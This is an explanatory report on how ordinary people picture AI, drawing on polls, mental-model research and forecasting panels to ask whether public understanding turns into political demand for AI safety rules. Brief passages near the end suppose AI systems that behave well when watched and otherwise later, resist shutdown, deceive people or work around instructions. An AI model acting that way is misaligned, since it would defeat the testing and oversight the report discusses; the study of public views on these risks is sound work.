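# How ordinary people picture AI progress, and what it does to political demand for AI safety

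## Mental models, policy support and political demand

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is what people believe and feel about computer systems that perform tasks once thought to need human intelligence, and what they want done about them. It matters to AI safety, the effort to keep such systems from causing serious harm, because many proposed safeguards are laws that would require tests before a company releases a system, require accident reports, or limit what anyone may build. Politicians write those laws, and most of the voters who elect them have no technical training.

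*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023. It finds general support for regulation, and low to middling trust in companies and governments to manage AI well. How these attitudes affect voting and other political behaviour remains an open question, according to the review. The answer may depend partly on how people picture AI.

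### What a mental model is

A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do and what would change it. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed the idea in 1943. He thought the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the results can guide decisions. A model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts that looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024, *Reasoning about possibilities*).

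Philip Johnson-Laird, who developed the modern theory, disagreed with Craik's view that people reason by verbal rules. He holds that they imagine the situations a description allows and accept whatever is true in all of them. This works well enough in daily life, but the models people form quickly leave out what is false, so they make confident mistakes. In one experiment, participants were told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or else Mark is at the window looking into the garden. They were then told that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most concluded that she is watching television. This does not follow, because the half of the sentence about Mark may be the true one, in which case Jane could be kneeling by the fire without watching television.

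A study of household heating shows how a mistaken mental model can affect behavior outside the laboratory. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats and found two theories of how they work. People with the "feedback theory" think the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. People with the "valve theory" think the dial works like a tap or a gas burner, so turning it further makes more heat flow. Engineers regard the valve theory as wrong. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but no hotter. A well-educated Californian whom Kempton calls Bill held the valve theory and compared the dial to a car's accelerator. He said that in a cold house he might turn it up high to get a lot of warm air out fast, then turn it down. This doesn't make the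 furnace produce heat any faster, and anyone who forgets to turn the dial back wastes fuel.

Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The estimate rests on small studies. In Wales, 62% of residents interviewed in 38 new houses thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned all the way up. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had first asked them about similar situations.

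But the wrong picture often leads people to sensible choices. Valve theorists expect a lower setting to burn less fuel, which gives them a good reason to turn the heating down at night. They are right about the saving, though it happens because a cooler house loses less heat. One husband, who correctly understood that the thermostat is a switch, argued against turning it down at all because he thought reheating a cold house would use up everything they had saved. Kempton therefore feared that teaching the whole country the engineers' view might increase energy use. You can't tell from a picture's technical accuracy whether it leads to sensible choices, so that has to be checked case by case. People's values also affect what they do. Bill thought cranking the dial up was "sinful", so he sometimes set it straight to the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold until the house warmed,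 as someone with the feedback theory would.

Bill's case also shows how hard these pictures are to change. During the interview, questions about his parents' furnace led him to work out a version of the feedback theory. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

### Comparing lay pictures with expert ones

During the 1990s, M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman turned the concept of mental models into a method for telling people about risks. Their rule is that a message should concentrate on what people need to know but do not already know (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues 2001, *Our Mental Models Approach*). They complained that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public ought to hear, and then blame the public when the message fails.

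*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) describes the method in five steps. Researchers identify the decision their audience faces and the science relevant to it. They draw that science as a diagram of causes and effects, called the expert model. They interview members of the audience at length, in the audience's own terms, then compare the answers with the diagram to find what each leaves out. Finally, they draft a message and test it, for instance by asking readers to think aloud as they read. An early case was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into houses. Interviews showed that people thought it contaminated a house permanently, like the waste at a toxic dump, which gave them little reason to test for it. In fact, a householder can readily fix the problem.

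The same kind of gap can distort views on policy. Ann Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*, gives the example of people who thought that getting rid of spray cans would do much to reduce global warming. Their concern was real, but the measure would not work. Bostrom also warns those trying to correct such errors that telling people how serious a danger is, without explaining how to control it, may only make them more worried.

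*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of the evidence, found more than 100 papers that applied the approach. Only 12 tested the resulting message against another one, and only five of those reported assigning people to messages at random. All 12 found some benefit, most often in what people knew afterwards. This is decent evidence that the approach works as a teaching method, but very little evidence about its effect on politics.

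### Attitudes, knowledge, mindsets and frames

People with different mental models of AI may support different regulations. Suppose one user of a chatbot believes that programmers wrote its rules line by line, so that after a harmful answer somebody can find the faulty line and delete it. That user may think it enough to fine the company until it fixes the fault. Another user of the same chatbot believes that it learned its behaviour from vast amounts of text, in ways its makers cannot fully inspect, and so has more reason to want tests before release.

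An attitude is a leaning for or against something, and both users might like the chatbot equally. Knowledge consists of facts a person has right, such as which company makes the product, and either user could learn many such facts without changing their underlying picture. A cultural mindset is a widely shared, rarely stated assumption that shapes how people reason about a subject, such as the assumption that new technology arrives whether anyone wants it or not. A frame is the part of a message that stresses some aspects of a subject over others so that listeners judge it differently, as when a speaker talks about AI in terms of jobs or national security.

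In the polling database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 88% of questions concerned what people think about AI, 4% what they feel and 7% what they do. That 88% includes both factual beliefs and evaluations, so researchers can have plenty of polling and still know little about how people believe AI works.

### Support without demand

Suppose a pollster asks a retired nurse in Ohio whether the government should require safety tests for powerful AI systems, and she sincerely says yes. Her answer counts towards policy support, the share of people who say they favour a measure when asked. When the pollster asks which issues will decide her vote, she names grocery prices and health insurance. AI has low salience for her, meaning that it matters little to her compared with other issues. She has not signed a petition or written a letter about the tests, and in November she votes for a senator who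 opposes them, because she likes his record on health care and has never heard his views on AI.

Political demand is policy support that reaches politicians as pressure, through votes, petitions, donations, protest or contact. Someone who supports a measure only when a pollster asks adds nothing to political demand, although the poll counts her the same as a campaigner who phones a senator's office every week. A measure can therefore have a large majority behind it in polls and almost nobody pressing for it, while a small group that cares a great deal may influence a politician more.

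### An argument in four premises

Anyone who expects a better public understanding of AI to produce stronger safety rules is relying on a chain of reasoning with four premises:

1. People hold a picture of where AI is going.
2. The picture affects which policies they support.
3. Their support becomes pressure on politicians.
4. Describing AI differently changes the picture or the support.

Each can fail while the others hold. People may have no settled picture, and may instead put one together from fragments when an interviewer asks. The education researcher Andrea diSessa raised this objection to research on how people understand physics, arguing that apparently coherent theories were loose collections of intuitions. Kempton thought the ideas in the heating interviews were more connected than that, but conceded that the word "theory" may suggest too much consistency.

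The best comparison for how people's picture of AI relates to their policy support comes from climate change. Dreksler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bergquist and colleagues that pooled results from 89 datasets. Support for climate policies was most strongly correlated with thinking the policies were fair and effective, and only weakly correlated with knowledge of climate change. If AI is similar, teaching people more facts about the technology will do little to increase support for AI policies, which will depend more on whether people think a rule could work. Someone who thinks nobody can steer AI has a reason to doubt every rule. But these are correlations, and people may also call a policy effective because they already like it.

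The step from supporting a policy to pressing politicians for it is the hardest to see in polls, because polls mostly record what people tell a stranger. Experiments can show that describing AI differently changes people's answers, but Bill's relapse is a reason to ask how long the change lasts.

### How to read the polls

A poll's accuracy depends heavily on how the pollster finds people. A probability-based panel recruits by random sampling, in the United States usually from lists of home addresses or telephone numbers, as Pew Research Center explains in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered, often for small rewards. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults from three panels of each type and found that the opt-in samples were about half as accurate. Most research on AI attitudes uses opt-in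 samples. Of 112 studies whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited online without any quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population.

The margin of error is how far a survey result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin is about plus or minus 3 percentage points. If 150 of the 1,000 are over 65, the margin for that group alone is 8 points, so an apparent gap between old and young may be due to chance. The formula doesn't include errors caused by bias in who joined the panel or by a loaded question.

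Question wording also affects answers. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer offers, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of American voters agreed in July 2023 that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. Acquiescence may explain some of that agreement. The paper also reports that 71% of respondents in an October 2022 global survey disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. This result is more convincing because acquiescence would lead people to agree with the statement. Forced-choice questions avoid the problem by making people pick between policies.

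In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of adults saw more risk than benefit in AI, 14% saw more benefit than risk, and 43% thought the two were equal. A headline reporting that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one would be accurate, but it could mislead readers by leaving out the largest group.

To test whether a message changes minds, researchers give randomly assigned groups different texts or questions and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text or question. Small effects need large samples, so with 500 people in each of two groups, a gap of less than about 6 percentage points could easily be luck. Most of these experiments measure opinions minutes after people read the text, in a setting where nobody argues the other side.

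Finally, campaign groups and parties commission many polls on AI, and they can choose the questions, publish the favourable answers and withhold the rest. Dreksler and colleagues point to medicine, where industry-funded studies reach pro-industry conclusions more often, and advise readers to check the exact wording and the full results. A poll can still be accurate when its sponsor has an interest in the result, but that interest is a reason to look for the same finding from someone who wanted a different answer.

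## What people think AI is and how it works

When Americans hear the term AI, they most often think first of chatbots. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology came to mind, and 29% named chatbots in general or a particular brand. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 3% named search engines. Almost everyone has now heard of AI, and 48% of adults in the same survey had heard a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About half of the adults did not use chatbots, so many people are picturing something they know only second-hand.

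When researchers ask people what AI is, four pictures recur. Some people see it as a lookup service that finds existing answers, and others as a tool that is good or bad depending on who uses it. Some see a rival for human work that also makes people lazier, and some see a mind with its own aims or feelings. The same person can hold several of these views and switch between them within one conversation.

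### The lookup service

The clearest evidence for the lookup picture comes from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and the firm Tavern Research. Mishra (2026) reanalysed the public data in *How do people think AI works?*. Most respondents (86%) correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer knew how chatbots produce their answers.

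| What the AI is doing when it responds | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, based on learned patterns (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

Random guesses among four answers would be right 25% of the time, so the public as a whole did barely better than chance. But people were not guessing at random, since nearly half chose the database. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% the database. Typing questions and getting fluent answers feels much the same whichever account is true, which may be why practice doesn't correct the mistake.

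The survey also asked how AI learns to write. 39% correctly said that it read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older people leaned towards the answer about programmers' rules, and the youngest adults were most often right. Since 39% got this question right and only 28% got the one about how AI answers right, at least 11% knew that AI learns from text but had a wrong idea of how it answers. They may think it stores everything it has read and looks up the right passage when asked.

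For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation watched people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" of information that humans had stored. Many participants treated links in an answer as proof that it was accurate and seldom opened them, and one American reasoned that checking was unnecessary because it was always possible.

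These interviewees also talked about what chatbots "know", "think" and "read". Sometimes this was only shorthand, but some people assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and so wrongly believed that its answer must match them. A person can therefore think of a chatbot as both a collection of documents and a reader who has understood them. CNTI chose its interviewees for variety and did not try to estimate how common these views are.

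The belief that chatbots look up their answers is partly right, because many can now search the web before they reply and show users a list of sources. It leaves out the next step, in which the system composes new text that may or may not agree with what it found. Only 51% of Searchlight's respondents knew that "hallucination" means that an AI has made something up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. People who don't use AI did slightly better than users, by 52% to 49%, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

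Mishra worries that people who think AI looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible for some users, including several of CNTI's, but it can't be true of most people. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 51% used AI for research. If close to 45% of the public pictures AI as a database, many of them must think the database is unreliable. People know from experience that reference works and websites contain errors.

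The lookup picture may affect what people think AI is good at more than how much they trust it. A YouGov poll from the summer of 2026, summarised in Opinion Today's *Opinion Weekend* (2026), asked Americans to compare AI with humans. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. Opinion was closer on complex reasoning, where 33% said better and 28% said worse. On creativity, more people thought AI was worse (37%) than better (25%). This ordering fits a picture of AI as a very large reference library.

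### Confidence and knowledge

People's confidence that they understand AI has grown faster than their understanding. The best recent figures come from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University researchers, which surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, respondents scored 48% on average. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

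People may know more about AI than they seem to from a score of 48% on true-or-false questions, which is close to what guessing would produce. In the Monitor's first wave, Rutgers gave people eight statements, three of them true, and let them answer "not sure". People who chose that answer when they didn't know would, on average, score lower than people who guessed, without believing anything false. In that wave, 23% of respondents got five or more right. Education helped only a little, with 29% of people with graduate degrees reaching that level, compared with 20% of those without a college degree. In a petition experiment in three countries, which a later section describes, 24% answered a knowledge question about AI correctly.

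Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Monitor's report, concludes that using AI seems to raise confidence much faster than it raises knowledge. That is a natural reading, but the survey can't rule out that confident people are quicker to take up AI. The survey used an opt-in sample, with quotas and weighting to make it resemble the population.

Despite their low scores, people have firm views about what AI should be allowed to do. The Rutgers researchers asked about five kinds of decision: who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide unsupervised, and 45% to 54% would keep it out altogether. In hiring, 34% would accept AI as an assistant, compared with 26% in parole decisions. Among respondents, 59% favored strict regulation and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation.

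People's views of AI don't seem to depend mainly on how they think it works. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence stayed at 46%. The two parties' voters probably didn't change their understanding of how AI works that much in under two years, so the shift more likely has to do with who they associate with AI.

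### Tool, product and rival

Quiz questions show which facts people have wrong, but they are poor at showing the assumptions people already hold about a subject. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social problems, looks for those assumptions. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes four cultural mindsets that, in the institute's view, make it harder for the public to see how AI can harm people.

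The first mindset is *AI as innovation*. People assume that technology exists to make life easier, so AI must be basically good, and they think more readily of the conveniences they can see than of the scoring systems that public agencies use to make decisions about them. In the second, *AI versus humans*, people see AI as a competitor that will take jobs and make people duller. They lose sight of the humans who build and direct it, so AI looks more independent than it is. In the third, *AI as a consumer product*, people see AI as a luxury that some can afford and others can't, which reduces questions of fairness to questions of price.

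The fourth, *bad actors, not rigged systems*, bears most directly on regulation. People who see AI as an objective tool conclude that any harm must come from someone misusing it. They want to catch the culprit, and FrameWorks argues that they underestimate the need to regulate the industry. Their reasoning fits a scammer who clones a grandmother's voice much better than a hospital algorithm that unintentionally ranks patients wrongly.

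FrameWorks based these descriptions partly on interviews from an earlier phase of research, before most people had used a chatbot. More recent open-ended answers suggest that the mixture persists. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 American adults answering questions aloud in March and April 2026 and grouped the transcripts. The largest group, 33%, was "concerned but mixed", meaning they saw some use in AI and worried about job losses, a lack of regulation and faked information. A few said, unprompted, that even the people building AI do not seem to be in control.

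Most of those respondents had little to say about individual AI companies because they did not know enough to tell them apart. Those who did have opinions mostly talked about ethics, privacy and surveillance, and whether a company put profit first. Answers to a separate question about Elon Musk's ownership of Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, depended less on the product than on how people already felt about Musk. When Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children, 34% reacted with outrage, many of them blaming Musk personally, and 13% had not heard of the incident. Blaming Musk is close to the bad-actor mindset, although here the bad actor owns the company.

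Slingshot quoted an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and asked people how that made them feel. In response, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to replacing workers with AI, and a smaller share were resigned to a process they thought had gone too far to stop. The question was not neutral, and a milder one would probably have frightened fewer people.

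Two questions about AI in war drew different responses. In one, respondents were told that the company Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, then asked what they thought of AI in war, and opposition dominated. In the other, they were told that the military had used AI to sift data and find more than 2,000 targets in Iran, and support was the most common answer. Slingshot Strategies attributes the gap to abstract versus specific wording. But the questions also describe different kinds of AI. Autonomous weapons act by themselves, while a system that sorts data for officers sounds like a tool. People may object less to lethal uses of AI when they imagine a human using it, though the questions differ in too many other ways to be sure.

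### A mind of its own

Few people tell pollsters that AI is a person, so researchers have studied the metaphors people use for it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…", telling them that accuracy did not matter. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors. These include a tool, a brain, a thief, a god and a "synthesizer", which covers images such as a chef combining ingredients. Comparing a chatbot to a chef describes how it composes an answer more accurately than comparing it to a library.

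To measure how human each metaphor made AI sound, the researchers used a language model that estimates which word best fits a gap in a sentence. They replaced "AI" with a gap and calculated

A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ],

where P is the probability the model assigns to each word. "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like. By this measure human-likeness rose by 34% over the period, and a separate score for warmth rose by 41%.

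The metaphors people used, together with the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much they trusted AI. "God", "brain" and "thief" were among the strongest predictors, and people who called AI a thief trusted it less. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to describe AI in human terms. Older Americans and people of colour also tended to trust it more, which surprised Cheng and colleagues.

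These people may not all believe that AI has a mind. Someone who says AI is like a friend may mean only that it is pleasant and always available, and the scoring method measures people's language, which can differ from their beliefs. The results for older people show how much the method matters. In the metaphor study, they described AI as more human than younger people did, but in Searchlight's survey they were more likely to think that programmers had written its rules. Perhaps they imagine an assistant that somebody programmed to be polite. The interviews with older people in a later section are a better guide than either survey.

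Believing that AI has a mind is also different from knowing what it can do without human direction. The Future of Life Institute (2025) tested American adults on AI's capabilities. Just under half correctly assessed its ability to deceive humans, and fewer correctly assessed its ability to act to avoid being shut down. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and decided which answers were correct, but its result suggests that many people who talk about AI in human terms underrate the abilities that worry safety researchers.

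### Defining AI as pattern-finding

The FrameWorks Institute has tested whether a plain definition of AI can displace these pictures. Its preferred definition describes AI as a computer process for "identifying patterns in large amounts of data". A longer version adds that AI isn't aware or conscious like humans are. The tests ran between July 2022 and August 2024 and included more than 8,000 people: 250 in a pilot survey, 7,867 in three survey experiments, 36 in focus groups and 100 in short interviews.

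The pilot began by asking people to define AI. Four themes emerged: AI imitates human intelligence, humans create it, it is computation, and it is a sentient, autonomous entity. Participants then answered nine questions about AI, read one of five versions of the definition, and answered the same questions again. Their understanding improved on average, and 21% said it had changed. This is weak evidence on its own, because every participant read some version of the definition and may have repeated what they had just learned. The brief also reports that in preliminary testing the definition led people to reject the ideas that AI is always accurate and that it is developing consciousness, but did not by itself make them see that AI can be biased.

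In focus groups and interviews, participants who had argued that AI thinks on its own and might one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness, and they began to talk about AI as something humans could direct. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because it wants the public to discuss bias and social justice, and it regards fears of a takeover as a distraction from those issues. The first survey experiment included questions about whether AI can think, feel or work without human input, but none about how likely a takeover is.

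Other messages also had some success. In the survey experiments, respondents who read that people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results were less likely to think that AI runs without humans than respondents who read nothing. Comparing AI to an amplifier that makes society's biases louder helped interviewees think of remedies, including more government regulation. But the second experiment alone compared 12 messages on several outcomes, and with that many comparisons a few will look successful by luck. FrameWorks also admits that people who hear its definition, that AI is only data processing, may conclude that AI is objective and free of error.

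A more serious problem in 2026 is that the definition suits AI agents much less well than it suits a program that scores loan applications for a human to act on. An agent takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out itself, for example by browsing websites, running code or sending messages. Its abilities do come from patterns in data, so the definition isn't false. But it leaves out what a safety rule would be about, which is what the system does between a person's instruction and the result. The added sentence about consciousness is irrelevant here, because an agent could empty a bank account without being conscious.

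People tend to assume that an AI with feelings is also independent, and that an independent AI has feelings, which probably explains why telling them that AI has no feelings was so reassuring. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. American adults read descriptions of a fictional assistant called Corion. In one experiment, some participants read that Corion enjoyed a cool breeze and had moods, and others read that it felt nothing. Neither description mentioned its independence, but the first group rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, participants who read that Corion set its own goals rated its sentience about 30 points higher than those who read that it could not. If people infer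 independence from feeling, telling them that AI has no feelings will also make it seem less independent, whether or not it is.

FrameWorks reasonably replies that people who think humans control AI have a reason to demand better control. Someone who imagines an unstoppable alien mind may see no point in writing to a senator. A definition could keep that benefit without falsely reassuring people if it described AI as software that companies build and release, and that can act in ways its makers did not intend. None of the five versions tested in the pilot used such a wording.

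### Two voters and one law

Carol, a hypothetical member of the public, thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. When she reads that one gave a teenager instructions for making a poison, she assumes the recipe was in the database and somebody should have taken it out. If a law required companies to test powerful AI systems before release and to be able to shut them down quickly, she would expect the tests to consist of inspectors searching for dangerous entries, which the company would then delete. The shutdown rule would puzzle her, because she thinks of a chatbot as an encyclopedia, which does nothing until someone opens it. She would prefer strict limits on what information a company may store.

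No company could meet Carol's expectations. The system composes its answer from what it learned across a vast amount of text, so there is no single entry for the recipe that anyone can find and delete. A safeguard that stops one way of asking may miss another, so testing a sample of requests can lower the risk but can't prove that nothing dangerous is left. If a system passes its tests and then causes harm, Carol will probably suspect that someone was careless or lied.

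Luis thinks AI has a mind of its own. He sees the shutdown rule as the most important part of the law, and he doubts the tests, since a clever mind might behave well while people are watching and do as it likes later. He might want the law to ban such systems altogether, or he might decide that no law could control them. His picture prepares him better than Carol's does for an agent that works around its instructions. But it can also lead him to blame the company too little, because if he believes the AI chose to do harm, he may not ask who gave it access to a bank account.

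Both would tell a pollster that they support the law, but they would disagree if a senator offered to drop the shutdown rule in exchange for tighter limits on data. A pollster who asked only about "safety rules" would miss this disagreement.

The Corion experiments suggest that having more voters like Luis might not help campaigners. Participants who read about an autonomous AI saw AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and by less in the largest, which had 1,451 participants. But their support for banning advanced AI did not change in any of the three experiments that varied autonomy. Descriptions of a sentient AI raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the last.

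Yet in all four experiments, people who saw AI as more harmful were also more likely to favour bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. These correlations don't establish that a frightening picture of AI produces support for restrictions. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that a description of one AI's capacities may be too narrow to change views on policy. A page about an imaginary assistant is also a small influence compared with years of films and news, and the policies were outright bans on advanced AI. The experiments did not test whether picturing AI as autonomous increases support for milder rules, such as testing or a shutdown requirement.

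## How fast people think AI is advancing

Polls about the speed of AI progress tend to combine three beliefs: how fast AI is improving, whether that speed is right, and whether it will end well. A school secretary might think AI has hardly improved since last year and still find it too fast for a school that has no rules about it. A programmer might think it is improving very quickly and be delighted. A pollster couldn't tell from either opinion whether that person expects AI to cure cancer or to put them out of work.

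### Too fast, or faster than expected

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026 in which 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. An AP-NORC poll, described in a later section, put the share who said "too quickly" at 64%. When Pew asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected it to be positive, 40% negative and 31% equally positive and negative. Pew prints earlier results beside questions it has repeated but prints none for these two, so the survey can't show whether more people think AI is advancing too quickly than did a year or two ago.

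Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a different question, whether AI was developing faster than people had expected. Of the 1,397 adults polled by telephone in March 2026, 51% said faster, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. These answers depend on what people had expected. A science-fiction reader who has expected talking robots since childhood may be less surprised than a neighbour who had never thought about them, though both have seen the same progress. Neither poll asked people how fast they think AI is improving, so the evidence on that has to come from forecasts.

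In every age group, between 61% and 65% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. Age groups differed more on its effect on society, with 48% of adults under 30 expecting a negative effect, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Only 23% of the oldest group use chatbots, compared with 66% of the youngest, so people who have seen little of AI's progress first-hand are about as likely to call it too fast as people who use it. Women were more likely than men to say AI was advancing too quickly (68% compared with 58%).

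At least 23% of adults think AI is moving too quickly without expecting it to have a negative effect on society. Overall, 63% say it is moving too quickly and 40% expect a negative effect, so at most 40% can hold both views.

Americans have become more pessimistic about how AI will affect them, according to Quinnipiac, which repeats some of its poll questions. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose less, from 69% to 74%, perhaps because it was already high.

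### What people forecast

Few surveys ask the public when they expect AI to bring about particular changes. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports on a questionnaire sent to a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024. About a quarter, 1,026 people, replied. The researchers asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. Most respondents (83%) expected major medical breakthroughs, generally within six to ten years, and 41% expected a major increase in unemployment. Only 28% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and those who did tended to think they were more than 20 years away.

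Yet 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. If superintelligence means exceeding human ability in every area, it is odd that more people expected this than expected AI to match humans at work. Some respondents may have doubted that any machine, however clever, could be a good nurse or plumber. Others may have been expressing unease about who is in charge rather than predicting a sequence of technical events. The survey is also two years old, and people may now expect these developments at different dates.

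In the United States, the Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares the public's answers with the experts' across 68 forecasts. The two groups agreed on what AI will be able to do in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. There were exceptions; for instance, the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving a major mathematical problem.

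The table combines results from LEAP and Pew's 2024 surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. Some of the LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

| Forecast | Public | Experts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2037 | 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |
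| Share of US work hours that AI assists in 2030 (median) | 10% | 18% | Stanford HAI |
| Share of US adults using an AI companion daily in 2040 (median) | 20% | 30% | Stanford HAI |
| Respondents expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42% | 58% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Respondents expecting fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% | Stanford HAI |

The AI Index's list of highlights evidently misstates the experts' forecast for work hours as 80%. The chapter in the same report gives 18%, about 8 points above the public's figure.

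The public thus expects slower AI progress than the experts do, but more job losses. Someone could reasonably hold both views, believing that employers will lay people off for AI that works only moderately well, or that people who build a technology underrate the damage it does. More recently, Quinnipiac University found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Among people with jobs, though, only 30% were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Most people seem to expect AI to take other people's jobs, which may limit how hard they press politicians about it.

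LEAP's public panel and its experts nearly agreed on short-term progress. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR estimated that a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already past the public's forecast for December.

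The public's long-range forecast is harder to explain. A straight line from 1.5 hours in April 2026 through 3 hours in December, which assumes no acceleration, reaches eight hours in the spring of 2029, eight years before the public's median date of 2037. The experts' date was also later than the 2028 date given by their own straight line, while the superforecasters' date of 2028 matches theirs. These medians come from separate questions, so it is possible that no single person held both views.

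The public also changed their minds less than the experts did. LEAP asked panellists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Half of the people Quinnipiac polled said AI had advanced faster than they expected, so people may find recent progress surprising without raising their expectations for AI much. But LEAP's public panel consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research, weighted to match the population, and a new random sample might answer differently.

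### Experts as a yardstick

A gap between the public and the experts doesn't prove the public wrong, because the experts disagree widely among themselves. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert's likely date was 2050. The definition was demanding, requiring a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a related milestone, AI that can replace a company's best human AI researchers, in 2027. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, note that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' warnings of imminent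 superintelligence.

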